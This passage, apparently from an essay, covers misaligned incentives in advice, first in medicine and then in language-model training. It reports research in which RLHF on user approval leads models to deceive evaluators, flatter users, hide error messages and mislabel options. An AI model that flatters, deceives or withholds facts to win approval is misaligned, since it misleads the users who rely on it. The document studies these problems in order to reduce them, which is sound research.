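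Each percentage comes from just 25 visits. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012) point out in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* that Lu was one of the two testers. They also point out that the results lose statistical significance without the cases in which both testers saw the same doctor within a week.

Currie and colleagues trained students to describe identical mild flu-like symptoms that didn't call for antibiotics. They sent five students to each hospital and varied one part of the script. In one version, the student gave the doctor a token gift such as a pen. In another, the student signalled that they knew when antibiotics were appropriate.

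| What the student did | Share who were prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63% |
| Gave the doctor a small gift | 50% |
| Showed knowledge of antibiotics | 43% |
| Planned to buy any drugs elsewhere | 12% |
| Showed knowledge and planned to buy elsewhere | 8% |

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports a similar fall, from 85 to 14 percent, in an audit by Currie and colleagues that also removed the financial stake.

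These audits are strong evidence of misleading advice. If the doctors had believed that flu patients needed or wanted antibiotics, most would have prescribed them wherever the patient planned to buy them. The effect of the gift supports the same conclusion, since a grateful doctor who thought that the student wanted antibiotics would have prescribed more of them. But Currie and colleagues also found that doctors gave noticeably worse service when they had no stake in the sale because the student planned to buy elsewhere.

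China abolished the 15 percent mark-up on drugs in public hospitals during the 2010s. According to *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, this shifted doctors' incentives from drugs to other services. Removing one margin while leaving the others unequal has this weakness. In Shandong province, clinics that lost their drug mark-ups seem to have compensated with more office visits. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) describes doctors who had to reduce drugs' share of medical spending. They prescribed fewer drugs but increased other spending, so total spending didn't fall. They did this only with insured patients.

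### A healthy tooth and 180 dentists

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth. Under Swiss guidelines, such decay should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Even so, 28 percent of the dentists he visited recommended fillings.

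An earlier draft, *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017), reports that the dentists who recommended treatment wanted to fill between one and six teeth, at an average cost of about $550, and that together they named at least 13 different teeth. This disagreement suggests that some of them misread the X-ray or follow different standards. Both problems would remain even if every treatment earned the same margin.

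But dentists with free time were more likely to recommend fillings. The chance of a needless recommendation fell by more than one percentage point for each extra day that a patient had to wait for an appointment. A dentist earns nothing from an empty chair, so even a filling with a small margin is worth selling. The link could also arise if worse dentists attract fewer patients. It made no significant difference when the patient mentioned that he had sent the X-ray to an online service for another opinion.

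### When the patient is a doctor

If pay distorts care mainly because patients know less than their doctors, it should have less effect on patients who are doctors. Birth records support this. Mothers who are physicians are about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and their choice of hospital and doctor explains only about a quarter of the difference. A hospital's financial incentives affect how other mothers give birth but have almost no effect on physicians. Physician mothers also have better health outcomes.

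The students in China who showed some knowledge of antibiotics gained less protection than mothers who are physicians. One sentence about antibiotics can't replace medical training, which lets a mother judge her doctor's reasons for herself. We can't tell from the birth records whether doctors tell physician patients more or whether these patients are better at refusing what they don't need.

### Gifts from drug companies

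Drug companies also give doctors meals, trips and fees for talks. Unlike commissions, these usually don't depend on any particular prescription. Currie and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spent $19 billion a year on marketing to 650,000 US doctors, or about $29,000 per doctor. They also describe two older studies of gifts. In one, doctors prescribed more of two drugs after the makers paid for them to attend symposiums. In the other, use of a drug tripled after its maker sponsored a series of medical lectures, although the doctors couldn't remember who the sponsor was.

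More recent US data link even one inexpensive meal to more prescriptions of the sponsor's drug. This may be partly because companies invite doctors who already favour their products. Doctors who can't name the sponsor are probably not withholding anything on purpose. The lectures may have changed their beliefs, in which case they gave patients sincere but biased advice, like the Canadian advisers who bought costly funds for themselves. These studies count prescriptions, so they don't show what doctors told patients about the alternatives.

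### Payment for results

Few payment-for-results schemes reward doctors for how patients feel or how long they live, which would resemble giving doctors a share in the patient's utility. Most reward recorded tasks, such as measuring blood pressure, or intermediate results, such as lowering it. Studies of these schemes rarely record what doctors tell patients.

The United Kingdom introduced one of the largest schemes in 2004. Family doctors could earn up to about a quarter of their practice's income by meeting more than a hundred targets. They met most of the targets in the first year, but care had already been improving. Among about 470,000 patients with high blood pressure, the scheme had no detectable effect on blood pressure, heart attacks or strokes. Some care that earned no bonus later improved more slowly than expected from earlier trends, which is consistent with doctors moving their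 effort to the measured tasks.

Some of the recorded improvement may also have come from better record-keeping. England dropped a number of the targets in 2014. Within a year, the share of patients with high blood pressure whose records mentioned lifestyle advice fell by about 60 percentage points. Recorded rates fell far less for tests that laboratories entered automatically. Doctors may have stopped giving the advice, or only stopped recording it.

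In the United States, Medicare paid bonuses of 1 or 2 percent to the hospitals that scored best on a set of quality measures. Over six years, death rates at the 252 hospitals in the scheme fell no faster than at other hospitals. Reviews of such schemes generally find small gains in recorded care, mostly in the first few years, and no consistent gain in patients' health.

In Ellis and McGuire's model, a doctor's α is already an informal share in the patient's benefit, and a formal share only adds to it. This may be one reason for such weak results. Suppose the doctor in the example receives 1 percent of the patient's benefit and values this income as much as hospital profit. Then α rises from 0.5 to 0.51. If the hospital earns $50 a day, the stay falls from 11 days to 10.98. If the hospital receives a fixed sum instead, the stay rises from 6 days to 6.08. Even a 50 percent share leaves a stay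 of 10.5 days if the hospital still earns $50 a day. The result that any positive share is enough applies to an adviser with no other stake, and few doctors are in that position.

Treatment also depends on patients, who have to take the statins their doctors prescribe. In a US trial with 340 doctors and about 1,500 patients, some doctors could earn up to $1,024 per patient for lowering cholesterol. In other groups, the patients received the money or the two shared it. LDL cholesterol fell by 25 points without any payment, 28 when doctors received it, 25 when patients did and 34 when they shared it. Only the shared payment clearly lowered cholesterol more than no payment did.

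Pay improves patients' outcomes more where treatment during a single visit makes a large difference. A trial in the Indian state of Karnataka paid maternity providers either for following guidelines or for good outcomes, and both payments reduced severe bleeding after birth by similar amounts. Providers with advanced qualifications did better when paid for outcomes, and they tried new methods to achieve them. Less qualified providers may not have known what else to try. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* concludes that financial incentives seem to affect whether doctors prescribe needless antibiotics more than whether they manage an illness correctly.

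Luck is another difficulty. Suppose two surgeons each perform 100 similar operations a year, and patients die in 2 percent of one surgeon's operations and 1.5 percent of the other's. The better surgeon will have fewer deaths in only about half of years. The bonus still rewards skill on average, but a risk-averse surgeon may not put much effort into earning it.

Surgeons can improve their results by choosing healthier patients. Suppose an operation raises a very sick patient's chance of survival from 50 to 70 percent and a healthier patient's from 97 to 98 percent. The sick patient gains 20 times as much, but a surgeon who receives a bonus for each patient who survives is more likely to earn it by operating on the healthier one. The surgeon can avoid operating on the sick patient by stressing the 30 percent risk of death and not mentioning that the risk is 50 percent without surgery. After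 New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons in the early 1990s, surgeons there seem to have operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse.

A bonus based on how much better each patient does than expected without surgery would remove this reason to turn her away. But somebody has to estimate the expected result, usually from the medical record, which doctors write. A surgeon who records every minor illness makes patients look sicker, so the results look better.

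## Training language models on outcomes instead of approval

AI developers can choose when to ask for feedback, and they often ask right after the conversation, when the user knows whether she liked the advice but not whether it worked. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Training then adjusts the assistant to write replies that this second model scores highly.

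### Why an immediate rating rewards false hope

If a user rates shopping advice before the product arrives, her rating depends on how well she expects the product to work, and much of that expectation comes from the assistant. Suppose again that a suitable product gains her 1 and an unsuitable one loses her 1. Suppose also that she believes what the assistant says, and that her rating equals her expected gain if she rates before the product arrives and her actual gain if she rates later.

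| The product | What the assistant says | Rating after the chat | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her | "Suits you" | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't suit her | "Doesn't suit you" | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't suit her | "Suits you" | 1 | −1 |

If the product suits 30 percent of users, an honest assistant gets an average immediate rating of 0.3. An assistant that calls every product suitable gets 1, although its users lose 0.4 on average.

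If she knew the assistant's policy, her immediate rating would equal her true expected utility given the message, and full disclosure would earn the highest average rating, as it does under a share. Immediate ratings therefore pass the test for commitment but fail the stricter test for unverifiable talk, which is the one that applies to most chatbot users.

### Evidence that approval misleads

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. They proved that if RLHF fails to produce the best behaviour under these conditions, the system must make evaluators overestimate its work (*deceptive inflation*), sacrifice real performance to make its good work more visible (*overjustification*), or do both.

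*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment that seemed to show this happening. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long stories and 18.3 percent on programming problems. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication, casts doubt on the story result. It points out that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model wasn't given the stories. Under those conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The replication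 covered only one of the experiment's settings and didn't repeat the tests on people.

The researchers who ran the replication don't dispute that training on approval can produce models that mislead users. They distinguish ratings by hired annotators, who can be given the facts, from ratings by users, who usually can't check them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI withdrew the update.

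*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a commercial chatbot, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore learns to give flattery high scores. Users also tend to skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and to rate the final answer, so the model scores long answers higher than questions. The developers stopped training directly on these signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

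*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If the transcript showed that the user had acted on the advice or adopted its value judgements, the share was well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. But if the user had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. Users can rate a conversation lower out of regret only if they have discovered that something went wrong.

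These data don't show how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues separately tested 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies, using one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The rate of harmful replies changed little. A reward model trained for honesty as well as helpfulness therefore seems less dangerous than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't remove the problem.

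### Asking after a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had raters judge advice after seeing its outcome rather than before. They simulated the outcomes because waiting for real ones is slow and letting people suffer bad advice for the sake of training is hard to justify. RLHS stands for *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. She talks to a shop's assistant, which can see a table of product features that she can't. She then buys one of three televisions or none. A *world model*, a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, for example that her new television doesn't have 8K resolution. She waits until after this simulation to say which of two shops' assistants served her better, and training uses her choice as in ordinary RLHF.

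The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Let a(m) be what she does after message m. Her average rating is

- Σ μ(ω|m) u(a(m), ω) if she rates immediately, and
- Σ w(ω) u(a(m), ω) if she rates after a simulated outcome,

where w(ω) is the probability that the simulator gives to state ω. In the first sum, the message changes both her action and the probabilities by which she judges it. In the second it changes only her action, provided that the simulator works out w without reading the message. Raising her hopes no longer earns the assistant anything unless it also leads her to an action that the simulator predicts will go well.

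But an inaccurate simulator can still reward a lie. Suppose the assistant knows that a product doesn't suit her, and telling her so earns 0. If the simulator gives the product a 20 percent chance of suiting her, persuading her to buy it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the assistant does better by telling the truth. If the simulator gives it a 60 percent chance, persuading her earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the error works like a commission on that product. To rule this out, the simulator needs at least as much information about the decision as the assistant has.

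### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The products came from ten categories, and each product had a price and eight features. A table listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate test cases.

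The customer's true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature she required. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she requires 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives her a utility of 1 and buying the other gives her 0.77.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new replies and adjusts the model towards those that the reward model scores highly.

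| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they required, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify its resolution, and she bought it. The model trained on simulated outcomes correctly directed her to the $1,438 one.

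PPO did more harm than DPO when feedback was immediate, as expected if PPO optimizes for approval more effectively. In the last row, utility stayed positive even with a much weaker simulator, which supports the argument about imperfect simulators. But 0.18 is a modest result. If the three versions of each feature are equally likely, at least one of three products has the required feature about 70 percent of the time, so a perfect adviser would average about 0.70.

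The restaurant and online course experiments had the same design, with ten cuisines and ten subjects in place of the product categories. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on simulated outcomes raised true utility.

### Tests on people and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

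| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. That rating correlated with true utility only for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes.

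The difference in utility is large, but the study covered only ten scenarios, and the significance tests treat all 200 participants as independent. The assistants' replies were also written in advance, and participants didn't spend their own money or experience the results of a purchase.

Training on shopping alone also changed how Llama-3-8B did on standard tests of honesty.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
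|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotting invented claims in summaries (HaluEval) | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Average accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Answers that shift with the user's preferences (TrustLLM, lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The differences are consistent in direction, and the model trained on simulated outcomes also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But on the two HaluEval tests, even the best version scored only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and sycophancy hardly changed.

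*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested the RLHF versions of the same models and found that RLHF had made them more indifferent to the truth. Because it used the same models, it is not an independent replication.

### What she never finds out

Liang and colleagues also report a case in which the assistant trained on simulated outcomes failed to disclose a cheaper option. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. The racks were adjustable, so she saw nothing wrong with the outcome and never learned that she could have saved $180.

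Giving the assistant a true share of her utility would have prevented this, because she is better off with the $770 model whether or not she knows about it. But she rates the purchase against the alternatives she knows about. In a variant called *oracle hindsight*, the rater receives all the relevant information, including facts about the products she didn't buy, which brought ratings closer to true utility. Developers can do this when they have a complete table of products, but no such table exists for choosing a career.

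A hired annotator with the product table could have caught most of the false claims without any simulation. Hindsight helps most when the rater can't check the facts at the time of the advice or when the facts don't yet exist.

### Simulated users, short horizons and luck

The method also depends on simulated customers behaving like real ones. Liang and colleagues tested this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and took the same action 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to be reassuring, since a simulator with only a 75 percent chance of matching the majority in each scenario would still match it in all ten about 6 percent of the time. Shopping for a product with one required feature is also easier to simulate than deciding whether to leave a marriage.

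The simulation has to stop at some point, and the assistant has no reason to mention harm that would appear after that. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows, but that period may still have to be long. If a user discounts the future by 1 percent a day, the first 30 days carry 26 percent of the total weight, and the first year carries 97 percent. An assistant trained on outcomes from the first month could hide that a laptop's battery wears out in six months without losing any reward.

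Luck can also lead raters who compare outcomes to favor the worse assistant. Suppose one assistant's advice always gains the user 0.4, while another's gains her 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and loses her 1 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. If raters see one outcome from each and choose the better one, the second assistant wins 60 percent of the comparisons. To avoid rewarding the gamble, a developer can ask raters to score outcomes on a fixed scale and average the scores over many outcomes.

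Averaging over many outcomes is harder with real users than in a simulation. If real outcomes are about equally likely to be +1 or −1, a developer needs about 1,600 users for each of two assistants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in their average outcomes.

### Using real outcomes

Recent studies have measured what happened to real users weeks or months later, but didn't train models on the results. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again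 two weeks later, and 60 percent followed even high-stakes advice.

Luettgau and colleagues found that advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use well-being as a reward. The advice may not have helped, two weeks may have been too short, or other events in people's lives may have mattered far more than one conversation. In each case, the model would have learned very little from the reward about which advice was good.

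Many users also never report back. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and only 439 completed a second survey about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates who is likely to return and adjusts the results accordingly. Its accuracy depends on its assumptions about why people drop out.

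Training could reward bad advice if some users don't answer. Suppose one assistant's advice leaves half its users better off by 1 point and the other half worse off by 1 point, while another's leaves every user better off by 0.4 points. If all the satisfied users answer but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, the first assistant's average rating is 0.6, although its average across all users is zero. Training would favour it over the better assistant. It would also favour replies that make disappointed users less likely to answer. A developer can reduce this bias by paying a small random sample of users enough that nearly all of them respond.

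Even a late rating is a report by the user, and the assistant may influence it. The assistant can offer an excuse for a bad result or persuade her that the result was good. If the advice has changed her tastes, she may also judge the result by a different standard. Sharma and colleagues list training on long-term user outcomes among the ideas that still need research.

### Choosing what to reward

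A developer can choose between scored forecasts, measured outcomes and outcome ratings by working through these steps.

1. List what could make the advice turn out badly for the person, when each problem would appear and who would notice it.
2. Score a forecast if the important facts will come to light whatever she chooses, as with a biopsy. If her choice determines which result anyone sees, use a reward that also covers the recommendation, such as correctness minus the Brier penalty.
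3. Use a measured outcome if it captures nearly everything she cares about and the assistant can't alter the record. The logarithm of her wealth may do for an investment, but survival alone won't do for an operation.
4. If only she can judge the result, ask her for a rating on a fixed scale once she has lived with it. Tell her first which alternatives the assistant knew about, and don't let the assistant ask the question.
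5. If the result would come too late for training, simulate it. Give the simulator everything the assistant knew but not what it said, and compare the simulated ratings with those of a random sample of real users.
6. Before release, collect both immediate and later ratings from the same users. If the later ratings are much lower, find out what the assistant led those users to expect.

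## When an assistant with the person's own goal still withholds

The rewards described so far are all meant to bring the assistant's interests closer to the person's. Suppose one of them succeeds completely, so that the assistant gains exactly when she does. If the assistant can influence her only by sending a message, and she responds to it perfectly, full disclosure is its best policy. But an assistant that also acts on her behalf over several steps, or that serves someone who makes mistakes, can have good reasons to withhold facts.

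### Assistance games

An *assistance game* models a person and an assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on her preferences, which she knows from the start and the assistant must infer from her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that what the assistant can learn from one of her actions depends on her whole policy, because the assistant has to consider what she would have done with different preferences.

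Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which a person and an assistant may each see only part of the world. They call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the rewards but give the person strictly more information. A pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected reward.

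A shared reward does remove some reasons to hide things. Suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The user can run an experiment afterward. She gains 1 from it if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log she doesn't run it, because she would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant switches on logging first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches on logging, even though the log exposes its failures. An assistant trained on approval can have the opposite incentive. Lang and colleagues found that RLHF may reward hiding error messages.

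Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing the person can't, at least one optimal pair of policies includes no interfering action. They find that the assistant may have reason to interfere when it knows something the person doesn't, when it needs to learn her preferences, or when she makes mistakes.

### Hiding one fact to signal another

Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Four are available, but only one works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove versions from the list. If it shows her all four, she picks the right one a quarter of the time. If it removes the three that won't work, she always picks the right one.

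Removing a version counts as interference, because the full list contains more information than a list with an arbitrary gap. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can infer from the shortened list which version works, and she can't infer that from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, a different policy with the same effects on the world and the rewards would give her strictly more information, assuming she knows which policy the assistant follows. They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere by this definition. The proof extends the argument with the die, since she can always add the noise herself.

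This result does not guarantee full disclosure. Other optimal pairs may involve interference, and training could find one of those. The user also never learns which incompatible versions exist. That doesn't matter for this installation, but it would if she later used the same list to choose a version for another computer.

A user who doesn't know the assistant's policy may conclude that the missing versions don't exist. Emmons and colleagues call the withholding interference rather than deception because a user who knows the policy can still form correct probabilities from what she sees.

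If the assistant can send her unlimited messages, it can leave the list alone and tell her which version works. At least one optimal pair of policies then includes no interfering actions. But messages take time to read, and she may not understand them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when assistants can write to their users. Current assistants already search the web and return only a summary.

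### Hiding a fact to learn what she prefers

In the second example, a user chooses between two computers in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether AMD or Intel made the processor. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. The right choice now is worth 1 to her, and the right choice later is worth 10.

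Suppose both computers on offer today are CPU machines, one from each maker, and the assistant thinks every combination of the person's preferences is equally likely. If she sees accurate labels and picks her favourite, the assistant learns which maker she prefers but not whether she prefers GPUs. It can instead label one machine as a GPU machine and see which she picks.

| Labels | What she does | Average gain now | Average gain later | Total |
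|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One falsely says "GPU" | Picks her apparent favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Accurate | Picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if not | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Accurate | Picks her favourite and says whether she prefers GPUs | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If she always picks her apparent favourite and can't say what she prefers, the assistant's best response is to use the false label, which is interference even at the level of whole policies. She loses 0.5 today but gains 5 later.

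In the third row, the assistant doesn't need to mislabel anything if she plays her part in an optimal pair. She could use her choice of computer as a code, but few people would choose a worse computer to send a signal. The fourth row is more realistic. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both parties can send unlimited messages, there is an optimal pair in which she takes what she sees at face value and picks whatever is best for her at the time, and the assistant never interferes, either in single actions or in its policy as a whole. A channel that runs only from the assistant to her isn't enough, because the assistant lacks information that she has.

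An assistant could simply ask about GPUs. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be tiresome when there are many. That is a reason to ask a few well-chosen questions, and it hardly justifies a false label that the user would probably resent if she found out. The reward in the example doesn't count that resentment. (The game also assumes that she already knows her own preferences and isn't still exploring them.)

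Good pairs of policies can also be hard to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a simpler game in which the two parties meet repeatedly. These methods rely on the person rarely changing how she signals her preferences, while the assistant adapts to her.

### Sparing a person who makes mistakes

The third reason applies even if neither party has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error in which a person chooses better options more often but not always. If one of two options is worth d more to her than the other, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes.

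She chooses between two settings for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she expects a difference of 4 after reading it. At β = 1, she then picks the better setting 98.2 percent of the time, and her average gain is 3.93. After reading the full page, she picks the better setting 99.9 percent of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1 percent of the time when it is 1, so her average gain is 3.86.

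The advantage of the summary depends on how error-prone she is.

| β | Average gain with the full page | Average gain with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

So the case for the summary is weakest for the people who make the most mistakes. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the expected gain when β is low enough, meaning the person errs often, but that at a high enough β it does lower the gain if it reveals only how much better the best option is. (Their printed statement of this second result reverses the inequality, but the proof is clear.) If the information can change which option is best, a careful enough person gains from it.

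This only weakly supports the common belief that detail overwhelms people. The calculation doesn't include the length of the manual page. The full page does harm only because she is less careful once she knows that little is at stake, and the loss at β = 1 is under 2 percent. Testing whether real users choose better from a summary would require experiments with people, which Emmons and colleagues leave to future work.

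The same model of error can make a selfish adviser more open. In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) study a platform that wants users to accept an offer. They prove that the platform's best policy gives less rational users at least as much information as more rational ones. In the commission example, the most profitable "buy" message left the buyer exactly 50 percent sure that the product suited her. A buyer who makes errors accepts such an offer only half the time. At β = 5, the assistant does best with a message that leaves her about 68 percent sure, and her average gain rises from roughly zero to 0.13.

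*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives another reason to withhold information from an imperfect reader. The adviser means well, but the reader finds it an effort to process information and may ignore some of it. Full disclosure isn't optimal in this model. However, the adviser doesn't take the reader's effort into account, so their goals differ slightly.

### What hiding costs

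When an assistant hides an option to signal what it knows, the person also loses information she could have seen for herself. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two features, both equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first feature of each product. The assistant sees the second feature of some products and can hide products from her, but can't tell her anything.

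Across 30,000 trials for each setting, when the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the average reward. As the assistant knew more, it did best to hide more products, up to a point. When it knew the second feature of two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five products and so make the choice itself. When the person chose more carefully, it did better to hide fewer.

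The averages are easy to calculate for a person who always picks the best product she can see.

| Products hidden | Assistant knows no second features | Assistant knows all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

She gains up to 0.08 when the assistant hides two or three products. If a fully informed assistant could tell her the second feature of every product, she would average 1.48, a gain of about 0.14. The game is therefore a better argument for letting the assistant explain itself than for letting it filter.

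### When knowing hurts

So far, information has mattered only because it changes what the person does. But hearing a feared diagnosis can make a patient miserable even if she does nothing about it, and she can't then ignore it. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study a benevolent expert who advises someone whose well-being depends directly on her beliefs.

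Let U(p) be the patient's expected well-being, including any distress her belief causes, when she thinks she is ill with probability p and takes the best available action. She always prefers more information to less if and only if U is convex. If U is concave, telling her nothing is best. When U is neither convex nor concave, full disclosure is optimal if U passes the test applied earlier to the assistant's payoff, which requires that, at every p, U(p) is no higher than her average well-being after learning the truth.

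A patient's fear of bad news doesn't by itself justify withholding it. Suppose her distress is proportional to the probability she assigns to being ill. The probabilities she might hold after hearing from the doctor must average to the one she held before, so her average distress is the same however much the doctor discloses. The doctor has a reason to withhold only if her distress isn't proportional to that probability, for example if being certain she is ill is disproportionately distressing. The doctor also can't report only good news, because she would infer from silence that the news was bad.

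An earlier draft of *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) works through a medical case. The patient chooses how strongly to treat a possible illness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ideal is 1 if she is ill and 0 if she is healthy, and her loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. She also gets k × p(1 − p) from being uncertain, where p is the probability she assigns to being ill. If every strength of treatment is available, her expected payoff is U(p) = (k − 1)p(1 − p), so the doctor should tell her everything when k is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1.

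Now suppose no treatment stronger than 0.6 exists, so she can't respond fully to very bad news. Let k be 0.64 and her prior probability of illness be 0.3.

| What the doctor does | Her average well-being |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | −0.076 |
| Tells her everything | −0.048 |
| Advises treatment if she is ill, and in one healthy case out of seven | −0.036 |

The last policy is the best one. It is the same garbling that an assistant on commission used earlier to sell more, but here it benefits her, and she would choose it in advance. Advice to have treatment leaves her 75 percent sure that she is ill, so she keeps a little hope. With this limit on treatment, full disclosure is best only if k is at most 0.6², or 0.36.

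Lipnowski and Mathevet also prove that if a patient dislikes information for its own sake, the doctor loses nothing by only recommending an action. If she suffers in proportion to how far her beliefs move from where they started, the best policy is to tell her everything or nothing. A person who struggles with temptation may be better off not knowing exactly what she is missing. An adviser should still tell her the return on her savings if that information doesn't make spending more tempting.

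The policy in the table depends on the patient's own k, which a doctor can't easily measure. A doctor who overestimates k will treat healthy people for no reason. The policy also requires commitment. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest that a legal right to see test results can provide that commitment, since the doctor then controls only which test to run.

### Checking whether a shared goal is enough

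Before relying on an assistant that shares the person's goal to tell her everything, a designer can check four conditions.

1. **A message channel each way.** The assistant should be able to explain what it knows, and she should be able to state her preferences without having to reveal them through her choices. An interface that only filters or ranks options fails this check.
2. **Correct updating.** Show users a shortened list or a summary and ask what they think is missing. If they believe it is complete, tell them what the assistant left out and let them see the rest.
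3. **Tolerable decision error.** Give some users the full facts and others a summary, then compare how well their choices turn out. If the summary does better, show it first and keep the full facts available.
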